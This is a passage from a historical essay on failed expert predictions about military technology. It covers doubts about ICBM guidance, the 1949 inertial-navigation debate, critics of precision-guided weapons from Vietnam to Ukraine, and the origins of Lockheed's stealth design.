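Bush's technical reasons were about range and precision. He thought the V-2, which carried a ton of explosive 200 miles, was close to the limit for a single-stage rocket burning chemical fuel. Designers could get more range by carrying less, building bigger or stacking several stages, but only at great expense. Gainor points out that Bush forgot about better fuels. The V-2 burned alcohol. By the end of the 1950s the Air Force had Thor, a single-stage rocket that burned kerosene, and *Part 1* of NASA's history *This New Ocean* gives its range as 1,800 miles. On precision, Bush wrote that nobody would trust scarce and expensive atomic bombs to a "possibly erratic carrier of inherently low precision".

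Bush's argument about cost also started from the V-2. Gainor cites an estimate that the V-2 cost Germany about half a billion dollars, a quarter of what the Manhattan Project cost the United States. According to *Part 1*, the Germans fired 3,745 of them. Each carried a ton of explosive, so together they delivered less than half as much as one of the ten-thousand-ton air raids that Bush used for comparison. He concluded that an intercontinental missile was a "fantastic proposal" as a way to carry high explosive or poison. Later practice supported this conclusion, since for decades the countries that built ICBMs reserved them for nuclear warheads. But his calculation did not cover a missile that could carry a one-megaton warhead, which has the force of a million tons of TNT.

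Bush also had a moral objection. Gainor cites Bush's biographer, G. Pascal Zachary, who explains that Bush worried Americans would see "push-button war" as an easy way out of the difficulty and expense of fighting. This objection did not depend on whether the weapon would work. It may have influenced his judgment of the engineering, though this would be hard to establish.

His opinion mattered because he ran the boards that coordinated American military research from 1946 to 1948, and in 1948 he advised the Secretary of Defense that long-range strategic missiles would be a waste. Other scientists disagreed. At the same Senate hearings in 1945, Leo Szilard, the physicist Philip Morrison and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Harold Urey spoke favorably of missiles with atomic warheads.

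The United States had no ICBM project between 1947 and early 1951, which fits Clarke's complaint that the Pentagon nearly abandoned long-range rockets. Gainor attributes this mainly to the technology. Early atomic bombs were weak for their weight, and nobody yet knew how to guide a warhead over such a distance or bring it back through the atmosphere without burning it up. He also says the Soviet ICBM program began in the spring of 1954, about the same time as the American one. If he is right, the doubters did less damage than Clarke thought.

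### The briefing of 1949

Engineers at North American Aviation believed they had solved the problem with inertial guidance, which steers a missile with onboard gyroscopes and accelerometers and no outside signal. The accelerometers measure how quickly the missile is gaining speed. Adding up these measurements over time gives the velocity, and adding up the velocity gives the distance traveled. The accelerometers sit on a platform that the gyroscopes hold steady while the missile turns around it. A tiny error in either instrument can become a large error in distance because the system keeps adding it up.

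The team described its results to Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force. He replied that they did not agree with what he had heard a few days earlier from Dr. X, the unnamed scientist who thought a 2,000-mile missile might miss by 150 miles. He asked the engineers to repeat the briefing with Dr. X in the room. John Barnes, the team's chief of guidance, had studied under Dr. X.

Barnes began with the V-2, which missed by a couple of miles at a range of 200 miles. His team's new components were 10 to 100 times as accurate in the laboratory. Even if they did only half as well in flight, he said, a long-range missile would be accurate enough.

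Dr. X accepted the improvement but thought that the longer range would cancel it. A constant accelerometer error of Δa produces a distance error of ½Δa t², where t is the flight time, so a flight ten times as long has 100 times the error. A gyroscope that drifts steadily tilts the platform further and further, which produces an error that grows as t³, so the same flight has 1,000 times the error. On this reasoning, if the new parts cut the 200-mile missile's error from 2 miles to 0.2, a 2,000-mile missile would still miss by 20 to 200 miles.

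### Why a round Earth limits the error

Barnes replied that this was correct for short flights, over which the Earth is practically flat. On a long flight the platform has to keep turning to stay level, because "level" at the target is a different direction from "level" at the launch site. After the missile has traveled a distance x, the platform must have turned through an angle x/R, where R is the Earth's radius, about 4,000 miles. The guidance system continuously computes x and turns the platform to match.

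The correction also acts on the error:

1. An accelerometer reads too high by Δa, so the computed distance is too large by some amount x.
2. The system therefore turns the platform too far, by an angle x/R.
3. On a tilted platform the accelerometer picks up a small part of gravity, equal to gx/R, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This has the opposite sign to the original error.
4. The net false acceleration is Δa − gx/R. It shrinks as x grows, and eventually it reverses.

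As an equation, this is x″ = Δa − (g/R)x, which is the equation of a pendulum with a constant push. Starting from no error, its solution is

x = R(Δa/g)(1 − cos ωt), where ω = √(g/R).

The error oscillates with a period of 2π√(R/g), or 84.4 minutes. A satellite in low orbit has the same period, as Dr. X remarked at the meeting, and so would a pendulum as long as the Earth's radius. The German physicist Max Schuler had published the effect in 1923.

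For an accelerometer that is wrong by one ten-thousandth of g, the error peaks after 42 minutes at 2 × 4,000 × 0.0001 = 0.8 mile, then falls back to zero. Dr. X's flat-Earth formula, ½Δa t², closely matches this curve for short times, when 1 − cos ωt is very nearly ω²t²/2, but it overstates the error on long flights. For a cruise missile that flies half a mile a second and takes 169 minutes to cover 5,060 miles, the formula gives an error of 31 miles.

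The same feedback works on gyroscope drift. If the platform drifts at a steady rate ε, the error is

x = Rε(t − sin ωt/ω).

This error grows as t³ over short flights, as Dr. X said, but only in proportion to t over long ones. The team's best gyroscopes drifted by about 0.01 degree an hour in the laboratory. Over one 84-minute period (1.4 hours), that drift adds an error of 4,000 × (0.01/57.3) × 1.4, or about 1 mile. Dividing by 57.3 converts degrees to radians.

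Schuler's effect would not have been enough without better gyroscopes. According to Bollay, the best wartime aircraft gyroscopes drifted by about 12 degrees an hour, and those in the V-2 were roughly ten times better. With the V-2's drift, the round-Earth formula still gives an error of more than 100 miles after 84 minutes, close to what Dr. X had told Symington. The error is only about 6 miles with the new gyroscopes, even using the flat-Earth formula. Over a flight of that length, the better gyroscopes cut the error about a hundredfold, compared with about sixfold for Schuler's effect.

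Bollay overstates how much the Earth's roundness reduces the error on longer flights. His worked solutions for students put the error from gyroscope drift over 5,060 miles at about 300 miles on a flat Earth and 1.9 miles on a round one, a reduction of more than a hundredfold. But a steady drift gives a flat-Earth error of εgt³/6, and his 300-mile figure seems to leave out the division by six. The correct flat-Earth error is about 51 miles, so the round Earth reduces it by a factor of about 26, which is still more than enough to defeat Dr. X's argument.

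Some errors are not limited in this way. If the platform's compass heading is off by 0.01 degree, a missile flying 5,060 miles lands about two-thirds of a mile to one side. Errors in height are much worse because they keep growing instead of oscillating. Gravity weakens with height, so when a missile is too high, gravity is weaker than its instruments allow for, and the correction sends it higher still. By Bollay's equation, an accelerometer error of one ten-thousandth of g would put the missile more than 700 miles off in height after 84 minutes, so a cruise missile also needs a barometer or a radar altimeter.

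### Ballistic missiles are a different case

Bollay adds that Schuler's effect, which won the argument with Dr. X, was of almost no use to the ICBM, and this weakens the story's moral considerably. Everything above applies to a cruise missile, which the guidance system steers for the whole flight. A ballistic missile is guided only while its engines burn, for about three minutes, and in that time the effect reduces the accelerometer error by less than half a percent. (The period gets shorter when the missile accelerates hard. Bollay gives 28 minutes for one climbing vertically at nine times the acceleration of gravity, which would raise the reduction to about 4 percent.)

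His argument did not apply to the ICBM for the simpler reason that three minutes of powered flight is too short for errors to build up much. A gyroscope that drifts by 0.01 degree an hour turns through only 0.0005 degree in that time. An accelerometer wrong by one ten-thousandth of g leaves the missile's speed wrong by about 0.6 foot per second. The missile then coasts for nearly half an hour, so it misses by about 1,000 feet. The miss can be several times larger, though still less than a mile, if the error lies along the line of flight, because an ICBM's range depends steeply on its speed when the engines stop.

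According to Bollay, Dr. X took this well. He said he "would not have thought it possible" for inertial systems to be very precise, and he wanted to see the flight tests.

The physics in Bollay's account can be checked without relying on anyone's memory, but his description of the meeting needs some caution. He wrote it in 1966, seventeen years later, and could not have remembered a conversation full of equations word for word. He was also on the winning side and was writing a teaching case whose stated moral is Clarke's law. A letter from Symington, printed with the case, supports the outline. Symington remembered both briefings, agreed that the second one changed Dr. X's mind, and thought that nothing had done more to keep missile development "on the rails". But he was answering a letter from Bollay, and he added that he was not enough of an engineer to judge the rest.

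### Gamow and the problem of the vertical

George Gamow, a prominent physicist on the guidance panel of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, had the more fundamental objection that inertial navigation was impossible in principle. *Inventing Accuracy* (Koch and Chanoch, 2011), a student paper summarizing the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's 1990 history of the same title, quotes Gamow's complaint that "the military was wasting money on something that fundamentally couldn't be done".

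The objection became known as the problem of the vertical. To keep a platform level, the guidance system has to detect which way is down. In an aircraft flying at a steady speed, a plumb line points toward the center of the Earth. If the aircraft speeds up at a tenth of g, the line swings back by almost 6 degrees, and each degree of error in the vertical corresponds to about 70 miles on the ground. An observer sealed inside the aircraft cannot tell this swing from a real change in the vertical, because acceleration and gravity have the same effects there. Koch and Chanoch use this principle to present Einstein as an opponent of inertial navigation, but the words they quote from him only state the principle.

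The principle still holds. Inertial navigation works without violating it because the system carries information from outside the box. Before launch, the crew enters the starting position and the direction of the vertical there. The gyroscopes preserve that direction, and the shape of the Earth determines which way is down everywhere else. A platform with Schuler's 84.4-minute period then stays level however the vehicle accelerates. Gamow applied a sound theorem to a case that did not meet its conditions, which is the same kind of mistake made by people who thought graphene could not exist.

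Part of his objection is still valid. An accelerometer cannot distinguish a local irregularity in the Earth's gravity from a change in the missile's speed, so designers of very accurate missiles have had to map those irregularities and correct for them in the guidance system.

Gamow's main opponent was Charles Stark Draper, who ran the Instrumentation Laboratory at MIT and had made his name with a gyroscopic gunsight for the Navy. In 1949 Draper organized a classified conference on inertial navigation and invited Gamow, along with all the groups the Air Force was paying to work on the problem. Gamow did not come, the others took his absence as an admission that he was wrong, and the funding continued.

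The evidence that inertial guidance could work came in 1953, when Draper's inertial system, SPIRE, guided an aircraft from coast to coast without a pilot's help. Draper's *The Birth of a Laboratory* (2019), the laboratory's anniversary history, calls this the first such flight. A year later the laboratory had a self-contained navigation system for submarines. North American's own inertial system, which came out of the missile program that Bollay's team had defended in 1949, later guided a nuclear submarine under the polar ice cap. None of these systems could have worked if the problem of the vertical had been a real barrier.

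MacKenzie asks how the experts came to change their minds, or, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Guide for reading MacKenzie* puts it to students, how the problem went from "a physical impossibility" to a "technical difficulty". Koch and Chanoch draw a mostly social explanation from his work. Draper had a chair at MIT, friends among senior officers and a seat on the same advisory board as Gamow. He also set up a graduate program whose former students became so influential that MacKenzie calls them the "guidance mafia". Draper got money by making a promise and used it to fulfill that promise, while rival methods such as navigating by the stars never received enough money for anyone to find out how well they could work.

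This explains well who got funded and when, but poorly why the aircraft reached the other coast. Koch and Chanoch write that Draper's word alone was enough to silence his critics. But North American's engineers defended the same idea against a different critic with equations and laboratory measurements, and the key result had been in print since 1923. MacKenzie does not seem to go as far as his summarizers. A student response on MIT OpenCourseWare quotes him conceding that "the material world cannot simply be shaped at will".

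### What the hydrogen bomb changed

While engineers were making missiles more accurate, weapon designers were building more powerful warheads, which could miss by more and still destroy the target. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the explosive yield. A bomb of about 20 kilotons, like those of 1945, wrecks most buildings within roughly a mile, so a missile carrying one has to land close to its target. A one-megaton warhead is 50 times as powerful, and its blast reaches about 3.7 times as far.

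The United States exploded its first thermonuclear device on November 1, 1952. It weighed about 60,000 pounds, far too much for a missile. The next year the Air Force asked the Teapot Committee, led by the mathematician John von Neumann, how small and powerful thermonuclear warheads might become. The committee reported in February 1954 that much lighter ones would soon be possible. According to *Part 1*, its members saw that lighter warheads would allow a smaller rocket and remove the need for high accuracy. A month later the Air Force gave its first ICBM, the Atlas, high priority.

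The Atlas's accuracy requirement was modest. FORCE's *How one man's vision and determination led to unexpected breakthrough*, an extract from a book about Draper, lists the missile's requirements as a one-megaton warhead, a range of 5,500 nautical miles and a circular error probable (CEP) of five miles or better. The CEP is the radius of the circle within which half the warheads should land. On Barnes's figures, the tenfold improvement the Air Force had wanted in 1949 meant an error of about a tenth of a mile, so the Atlas requirement was about fifty times looser. Draper said at the time that he could foresee a CEP much better than five miles.

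Stever (2002), an engineer who advised the Air Force, recalls in his memoir *In War and Peace* an even more relaxed view, that after the first Soviet bomb a miss of a few tens of miles might be good enough. This is hard to believe of a fission bomb, which would leave a city standing if it landed ten miles outside it. Even a one-megaton warhead would do little serious damage at that distance.

The looser requirement also helped the case for inertial guidance against radio guidance, the main alternative. Many engineers considered radio more accurate because a large ground computer could track the missile and send it corrections, but an enemy might jam the signal. The first Atlases in service combined the two methods. According to Koch and Chanoch, Draper's allies argued that accuracy mattered little if the plan was to destroy the Soviet Union in a single blow, and inertial guidance eventually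 replaced radio. Convair, which built the Atlas, had already approached Draper in 1953. Its engineers admired SPIRE's performance but disliked its bulk, and Draper won a study contract by promising smaller components.

Soon after the 1949 briefing, the Air Force asked North American to redirect its missile work toward longer ranges. In 1957 the Air Force canceled the company's Navaho cruise missile program, after 11 years and $680 million. The Atlas first flew the same year and became operational in September 1959.

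Theoretical work in 1949 refuted Dr. X's claim that errors must grow as the square or cube of the flight time, and flights in the 1950s confirmed that inertial systems could navigate over long distances. Bush's worry about precision was reasonable for a missile carrying a scarce 20-kiloton bomb, but the first ICBMs needed less precision because their warheads could destroy a city even if they missed by a few miles.

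Later ICBMs met it anyway. Accuracy figures were still classified when Bollay wrote, but published estimates for the Peacekeeper, which the United States deployed in 1986, put half its warheads within roughly 100 meters of the target after a flight of about 6,000 miles. The missile used inertial guidance without satellites. Dr. X had expected an error of 150 miles, about 2,400 times as large, at a third of the range. The published estimates come from test flights over the Pacific. No test has flown over the Arctic to Russia, where the irregularities in gravity are different, and critics have argued that the missiles would be less accurate in a real war. But even if the error were ten times as large, half the warheads would still land within a mile of the target.

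## The verdict that precision weapons would fail in battle

A nuclear warhead can miss by a mile and still destroy a city, but an ordinary bomb has to land within a few yards of a bridge or a tank. In the 1960s American engineers began building precision-guided munitions, which achieve this accuracy by correcting their course all the way to the target. Over the next two decades a group of critics in Washington argued that these weapons, and the electronics that came with them, would disappoint in a real war because they would be unreliable, too expensive and vulnerable to countermeasures. The critics did not argue that the weapons were physically impossible, and could hardly have done so after May 1972, when American jets used laser-guided bombs to knock out the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, which had survived hundreds of earlier attacks.

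### The reformers' case

The critics called themselves military reformers. John Boyd, a retired Air Force colonel, led them, and the journalist James Fallows popularized their ideas. Fallows's 1979 cover story for *The Atlantic* grew into his book *National Defense* (1981), according to Spinney (2014) in *The Case for Military Reform*. Fallows blamed a "culture of procurement" that, according to Kirkus Reviews, was driven by a consumer's appetite for high technology and by bureaucratic infighting. He wanted the Pentagon to judge weapons by what had mattered in combat. The New York Review of Books agreed with him that fighter designers had instead pursued top speed and complex electronics.

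Pierre Sprey, another reformer, was for decades the press's favorite critic of expensive aircraft. *Why so many of us were wrong about missile defense*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, argues that he had little expertise and played a very minor part in designing the planes he was known for. The post relies mostly on the work of amateur researchers online, but the dispute is a reason to rely on someone with better access to the data for the reformers' case.

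The Pentagon analyst Franklin Spinney made the case in detail in *Defense Facts of Life* (1980). He denied opposing advanced technology, which he distinguished from complexity. (A hostile 1988 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine still described the reformers as wanting older and simpler weapons.) He called a system complex if the number and arrangement of its parts made the whole hard to understand. Such a system is also hard to keep working. If a weapon needs 100 parts to work at once and each is 99 percent reliable, the weapon works only 37 percent of the time.

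Spinney had good evidence that the Pentagon underestimated this problem. The Air Force had predicted that the F-111D bomber's electronics would run more than 60 hours between failures and need 1.42 hours of maintenance labor per flight. In 1980 they ran less than three hours between failures and needed 33.6 hours of labor per flight. The Sparrow, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, destroyed its target on 8 to 13 percent of shots in Vietnam, at most a fifth of what planners had expected.

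Spinney also argued that nobody would find out about such failures in time. A complex missile can fail in more ways than a simple one, so it needs more test firings, but the services fired complex missiles less often because each shot cost more. The Navy's Phoenix, the most expensive missile of all, was meant to stop a mass attack by aircraft that were jamming its radar, but Spinney said the Navy had never tested it against numerous targets under jamming. An Air Force study of a missile that existed only on paper predicted that F-15s carrying it would shoot down 955 enemy fighters for each F-15 lost. The study reached a four-star general before anyone seriously questioned it.

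The day before the date on Spinney's paper, William Perry, who ran research and engineering at the Pentagon, made the opposing case to a Senate subcommittee. *Impact of Technology on Military Manpower Requirements, Readiness, and Operations* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 1980) records that the chairman, Sam Nunn, shared some of the reformers' worries. He noted that only 56 percent of the Air Force's F-15s had been fit to fly their missions in 1979. Perry replied that good technology could hide its complexity from the user, as a pocket calculator does. He promised a new generation of guided weapons that would work in nearly all weather and destroy the target with the first shot. His written statement also called for guidance systems that would hit "even when countermeasures are employed".

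Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984) dismissed the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, as a "toy-sized machine". It had little fuel for chasing an airplane that turned sharply, and its warhead was about the size of a hand grenade. Two years later, Afghan guerrillas began shooting down Soviet aircraft with it. Historians still argue about how many aircraft it brought down, but it worked in war. U.S. Naval Institute's *Being Right Too Soon* (1983) argued more carefully that the United States might be right about guided weapons in the long run and still harm itself by relying on them too early.

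### The arithmetic of accuracy

To guide a bomb by laser, someone in an aircraft or on the ground points a pulsed laser at the target, which scatters the light in all directions. A detector in the bomb's nose is divided into four quarters. If more light falls on one quarter than on the others, the bomb is pointing away from the target, and its fins steer it until all four receive equal light. The pulses follow a code, so the bomb can ignore other lasers. But clouds, smoke and dust can block the light, and the laser has to stay on the target until the bomb arrives.

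This matters so much because the number of unguided bombs needed grows with the square of their error. If bombs scatter equally in all directions around the aiming point, the chance that one lands within a distance r is

p = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²),

where CEP is again the radius within which half of them land. A building 60 feet by 100 feet has the same area as a circle with a radius of 44 feet. Putting r = 44 into the formula gives:

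| Weapon | Typical CEP | Chance of a hit | Bombs per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bomber, Second World War | 3,300 feet | 0.012% | about 8,200 |
| Fighter-bomber, Vietnam | 400 feet | 0.8% | about 120 |
| Fighter with a bombing computer | 200 feet | 3% | about 31 |
| Laser-guided bomb | 10 feet | nearly 100% | 1 |

The US Air Force's often-quoted estimates are of the same order, at about 9,000 bombs for a target of this size in the Second World War and 176 in Vietnam. The last line of the table assumes that the crew has found the right building, that the laser can reach it and that every part of the bomb works, all of which the reformers doubted.

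### The test of 1991

The first large test was the 43-day air campaign against Iraq in January and February 1991. Television showed bombs flying down ventilation shafts, and Texas Instruments advertised its newest laser guidance kit with the slogan "one target, one bomb". Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, later checked such claims against the military's own records. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that only 8 percent of the munitions were guided, although they made up 84 percent of the cost. (It also gives a ratio of one guided munition to 19 unguided, which would be 5 percent.)

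In a sample of 20 targets attacked with the Texas Instruments kit, every target had received at least two bombs, with an average of four and a maximum of ten. The Pentagon had said that 80 percent of the bombs dropped by the F-117 stealth aircraft hit their targets. GAO put the chance that a planned F-117 strike would hit at 41 to 60 percent, partly because a quarter of scheduled strikes released no bomb and about a third of the reported hits lacked support or conflicted with other evidence. Haze, smoke and humidity also blinded sensors that their makers had promised would work in any weather. The weapons Perry had described, which would hit on the first shot in nearly all weather, did not yet exist in 1991.

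These findings caused a long quarrel. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* attacked an earlier summary of the review, saying it was difficult to imagine worse military advice. The Spokesman-Review reported in 1997 that John Dingell, the congressman who had requested the review, saw a pattern of misleading claims, and that a Pentagon official had issued a rebuttal. POGO's *High Tech Weapons in Desert Storm*, a paper by critics of Pentagon spending, said it was not meant to disparage the weapons and objected only to crediting them with the whole victory.

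GAO's figures reflect badly on the manufacturers, but they refute the claim that guided weapons would be too fragile to work in war. Even a 41 percent chance of a hit is more than ten times the 3 percent listed in the table for a good unguided bomb. The average of four bombs per target probably overstates how many were needed, since crews often dropped more before anyone had assessed the damage. GAO concluded that point targets clearly took fewer laser-guided bombs than unguided ones, and it found no sign that either kind had systematically failed.

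The objection that guided weapons cost too much was better supported. A laser-guided bomb cost more than $30,000 and an unguided one $649. Four guided bombs therefore cost about $120,000, while the 31 unguided bombs in the table cost about $20,000. Records from a small number of bridges also showed that destroying a bridge took far more unguided bombs than guided ones, but the guided ones cost substantially more in total. Commanders told some pilots to save guided weapons for valuable targets such as tanks and leave the trucks alone.

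But this leaves out the cost of lost aircraft. Dropping 31 bombs takes 16 flights at two bombs per flight. Iraq shot down a little under one aircraft per thousand strikes, and an F-16 cost roughly $20 million, so the expected loss is about $240,000 for 16 flights, compared with about $30,000 for two flights with guided bombs. On these rough figures, the guided attack is cheaper overall, and it would be much cheaper against stronger defenses. GAO warned that the comparison depends on circumstances, because a pilot guiding a bomb has to fly straighter and is easier to hit.

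The Gulf War provided very little evidence of how precision weapons would perform against countermeasures. Iraq used few electronic countermeasures, if any, and hardly contested the air, and the coalition had nearly six months to prepare.

### Early doubts about GPS

Satellite guidance solved the weather problem because the bomb did not need a view of its target. The satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) broadcast their positions and the exact time. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite by multiplying the signal's travel time by the speed of light. Its cheap clock is always slightly wrong, and an error of a millionth of a second would put every distance off by 300 meters. The receiver therefore needs signals from four satellites to solve for its three position coordinates and its clock error. A bomb with such a receiver steers to a set of coordinates through cloud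 or smoke, using inertial guidance between fixes.

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) uses GPS as an example of a technology that met strong early doubts, and cites a 1977 General Accounting Office report among the criticisms. That report, *Comparison of the NAVSTAR Program with the Acquisition Plan* (Staats, 1977), criticizes the Pentagon for choosing satellites before stating what problem it needed to solve, and for not letting industry propose rival solutions to NAVSTAR, as the GPS program was named. It does not judge the technology infeasible and largely accepts the technical claims, repeating that users would know their position to within about 10 meters and that the system would be "difficult for an enemy to jam or destroy".

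A second report, GAO's *Status of the NAVSTAR Global Positioning System* (1977), came closer to doubting the technology. It said in March of that year that the program had run into development problems, that some of the solutions were untested, and that nobody had established what performance particular users required. By February 1980, after trials with the early satellites, GAO had changed its view. *NAVSTAR Should Improve the Effectiveness of Military Missions* (1980) said that the system had proved significantly more accurate than any existing navigation aid. GAO was right to worry about the schedule, though. The Pentagon had planned to finish the system in 1987, but it became fully operational only in 1995.

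In 1991 the system was still incomplete, and Lin notes that the portable receivers weighed eight kilograms and were hard to use. Soldiers carried them anyway because the desert has few landmarks. Within a decade the Air Force was fitting ordinary bombs with a satellite guidance kit called the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), for about $20,000 each. Issues in Science and Technology's *How Smart Have Weapons Become?* describes how American forces in Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003 used it to "bomb by navigation", with observers supplying the coordinates. About two-thirds of the munitions coalition aircraft dropped on Iraq in 2003 were guided. The critics had expected high prices to keep such weapons scarce, but guided bombs became cheap enough to use in large numbers.

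### Jamming in Ukraine

Satellite guidance, unlike laser guidance, is vulnerable to radio jamming. A GPS signal is so weak after traveling from orbit that a simple antenna collects only about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. A 10-watt jammer ten kilometers away delivers more than 100,000 times as much. The receiver can use the satellites' known code to pick their signal out of much stronger noise, but strong enough jamming still blocks it. GAO had mentioned the danger in a footnote in 1997, when the Navy was adding GPS to its Tomahawk cruise missiles.

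Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 finally tested these weapons against an army with many jammers. The clearest case is the Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS and costs about $100,000. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that 70 percent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6 percent did six weeks later. He did not explain how these rates were measured, but a confidential Ukrainian assessment that *The Washington Post* obtained that year also put the success rate below 10 percent. By Patt's figures, the cost per hit rose from about $140,000 to $1.7 million.

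A weapon that can fall back on inertial guidance loses less accuracy when GPS is unavailable. The Air Force's specification for the JDAM is a CEP of 13 meters with GPS and 30 meters without it, for flights of up to 100 seconds. For the building in the table, losing GPS raises the number of bombs needed per hit from about two to about eight, compared with 120 in Vietnam. The version that Ukraine uses glides for longer, which gives its inertial errors more time to grow.

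Both sides adapted to jamming. In 2024 the US Air Force ordered seekers that let a JDAM fly toward a jammer and destroy it. Russia fitted its own satellite-guided glide bombs with antennas made of several elements. Such an antenna combines the signals from its elements to block reception from a few chosen directions. With four elements it can block three jammers, so Ukraine set up more jammers, and Russia moved to eight elements and then more. Neither army publishes its hit rates, so outsiders rely on testimony, leaks and interviews that lag behind the fighting.

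The reformers were therefore right that countermeasures can sharply reduce a guided weapon's performance once an opponent has studied it. The stronger claim, that countermeasures would make guided weapons useless in war, has proved wrong in Ukraine too. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming. They also estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment. These drones cost hundreds of dollars each, so an army can afford to lose most of them. Spinney had wanted weapons cheap enough to use in large numbers, and in Ukraine many of those weapons are guided. Since 2024 both armies have also flown drones that trail a thin optical fiber back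 to the operator. The fiber limits their range and sometimes snaps, but there is no radio link to jam.

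## The verdict that aircraft could not be hidden from radar

The war of October 1973 raised doubts about whether aircraft could get close enough to their targets to drop guided bombs. Israel lost 109 aircraft in 18 days, mostly to Soviet-made, radar-guided missiles and guns. *Skunk Works* (Rich and Janos, 1994), the memoir of the engineer who ran Lockheed's first stealth program, describes a Pentagon briefing two years after the war. Analysts had applied the Israeli loss rate to a war with the Soviet Union and concluded that such losses would ruin the American air force in 17 days.

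DARPA was already looking for ways to make aircraft harder to detect, after a study in the early 1970s showed how vulnerable they had become, according to DARPA's *Have Blue and Stealth Technology*. The Air Force was less interested. Most of its planners thought radar had improved too much for aircraft to hide from it, and they put their money into the B-1, a bomber meant to avoid radar by flying just above the treetops. Skeptics of stealth doubted that anyone could shrink an aircraft's radar echo far enough, that an aircraft of the necessary shape could fly, and that it would survive against a real air defense.

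### Why small reductions looked pointless

An object's radar cross-section is its apparent size on radar, given as an area. A large metal sphere has a radar cross-section equal to the area of its outline, so engineers can describe any echo by the size of the sphere that would produce the same echo.

A radar signal weakens twice. On the way out it spreads over a sphere of area 4πR², where R is the distance to the aircraft. The aircraft scatters some of it, and the echo spreads over another 4πR² on the way back. The power that returns to the radar is therefore proportional to σ/R⁴, where σ is the cross-section. The radar needs some minimum power to notice anything, which gives a maximum detection range of

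R = k σ^(1/4),

where k depends on the radar. Suppose a radar can see an ordinary aircraft at 100 miles, and the aircraft flies straight at it at 500 miles an hour:

| Cross-section divided by | Detection range | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 miles | 12 minutes |
| 10 | 56 miles | 6.7 minutes |
| 100 | 32 miles | 3.8 minutes |
| 1,000 | 18 miles | 2.1 minutes |
| 10,000 | 10 miles | 1.2 minutes |

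Until 1975, engineers had achieved only the reductions in the top half of this table. Lockheed Martin's *Inside Skunk Works Podcast* says the company cut an earlier aircraft's radar cross-section by 90 percent, which leaves more than half the detection range. DARPA calls the A-12 and SR-71 spy planes of the 1960s the first real success in reducing radar cross-section. The SR-71 had about a hundredth of the cross-section of the Navy's F-14 fighter, but radar could still detect it at about a third of the distance. An engineer who had struggled to cut the cross-section tenfold, and had shortened the detection range by less than half, had good reason to think the effort pointless.

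Reducing an aircraft's radar cross-section by a factor of 10,000 cuts the range at which a radar can see it from 100 miles to 10. Radars 100 miles apart, whose coverage had overlapped heavily, would then have an 80-mile gap between them. To restore the old range by raising transmitter power alone, the defender would need 10,000 times as much. A missile crew would also have only about a minute to find the aircraft, aim and fire. Ben Rich thought defenders would shoot down an aircraft they first saw at 50 miles but would run out of time if they first saw it at 15. Shortening the detection range that much takes a 120-fold reduction in cross-section.

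### Kelly Johnson's quarter

Lockheed's secret design division, the Skunk Works, had built the U-2 and the SR-71 under Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, perhaps the most respected aircraft designer in the country. Rich succeeded him in January 1975, and Johnson stayed on as a consultant. That spring Denys Overholser, a mathematician on the staff, showed Rich a sketch of a diamond-shaped aircraft made of flat panels. Overholser predicted that its radar cross-section would be a thousandth that of the D-21 drone, the least visible aircraft the division had built.

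Johnson called the prediction "theoretical claptrap" and bet Rich a quarter that the D-21 had the smaller cross-section. He said the design would "never get off the ground". He also thought missiles had made bombers obsolete, so the government would never spend much on stealth even if it worked.

Other senior designers agreed with him. Dick Cantrell, the head of aerodynamics, suggested burning Overholser at the stake, but after listening to him for a couple of hours he promised to make the thing fly however ugly it was. A hydraulics specialist called the design "a flying engagement ring". Remarks like these show the mood, but they contain no argument to check. (Lockheed Martin's *Ben Rich* says that naysayers also named it the "Hopeless Diamond". In the memoir, Overholser uses the name himself when he hands over the sketch.)

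On September 14, 1975, Lockheed put wooden models of the diamond and the drone side by side in a test chamber. The diamond's radar cross-section was one-thousandth of the drone's, as Overholser had predicted. Johnson paid Rich for the lost bet and told him, "Don't spend it until you see the damned thing fly."

### What Ufimtsev and Overholser could calculate

A flat metal panel facing a radar gives an enormous echo. Its cross-section is

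σ = 4πA²/λ²,

where A is its area and λ is the wavelength. For a panel of one square meter and a wavelength of 3 cm, that comes to about 14,000 square meters. But the panel reflects like a mirror, in a narrow beam, and if the designer tilts it, nearly all of that energy goes somewhere else. An aircraft made entirely of tilted panels should therefore be very hard to see from most directions.

The remaining echo comes from diffraction, the weak scattering from the panels' edges. The usual approximation treated each patch of metal as part of an endless flat sheet, so it described edges poorly. This hardly mattered for ordinary aircraft, because their direct reflections were much stronger than the scattering from their edges. On a stealth aircraft, however, the edges produced most of the echo, so the approximation failed to predict it accurately.

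Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist, had worked out the missing correction. He started from the exact solution for a wave striking a wedge and derived the extra current that flows near an edge. Adding the edges' contribution to that of the surfaces gives an accurate total. His work appeared as a book in Moscow in 1962, and the US Air Force had it translated in 1971. Rich and Janos incorrectly describe it as a forty-page paper published nine years before Overholser found it.

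Overholser and a retired colleague, Bill Schroeder, turned the theory into a computer program called Echo 1 in five weeks. It divided an aircraft into flat triangles, calculated the echo from each and added the results. According to DARPA, the designers chose flat facets instead of a smooth surface because the program could calculate in only two dimensions. The limits of 1975 computers, not physics, thus led to the facets. Johnson had preferred smoothly curved shapes, and the B-2 bomber, which Northrop designed with far more powerful computers, has them.

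Johnson later questioned Overholser closely and was astonished to hear that a fighter and an aircraft carrier of the same faceted shape would look equally large on radar. This is true of the echo from a sharp corner, which does not depend on the size of the panel behind it, but not of the echo from a long straight edge that faces the radar squarely.

### The model on the pole

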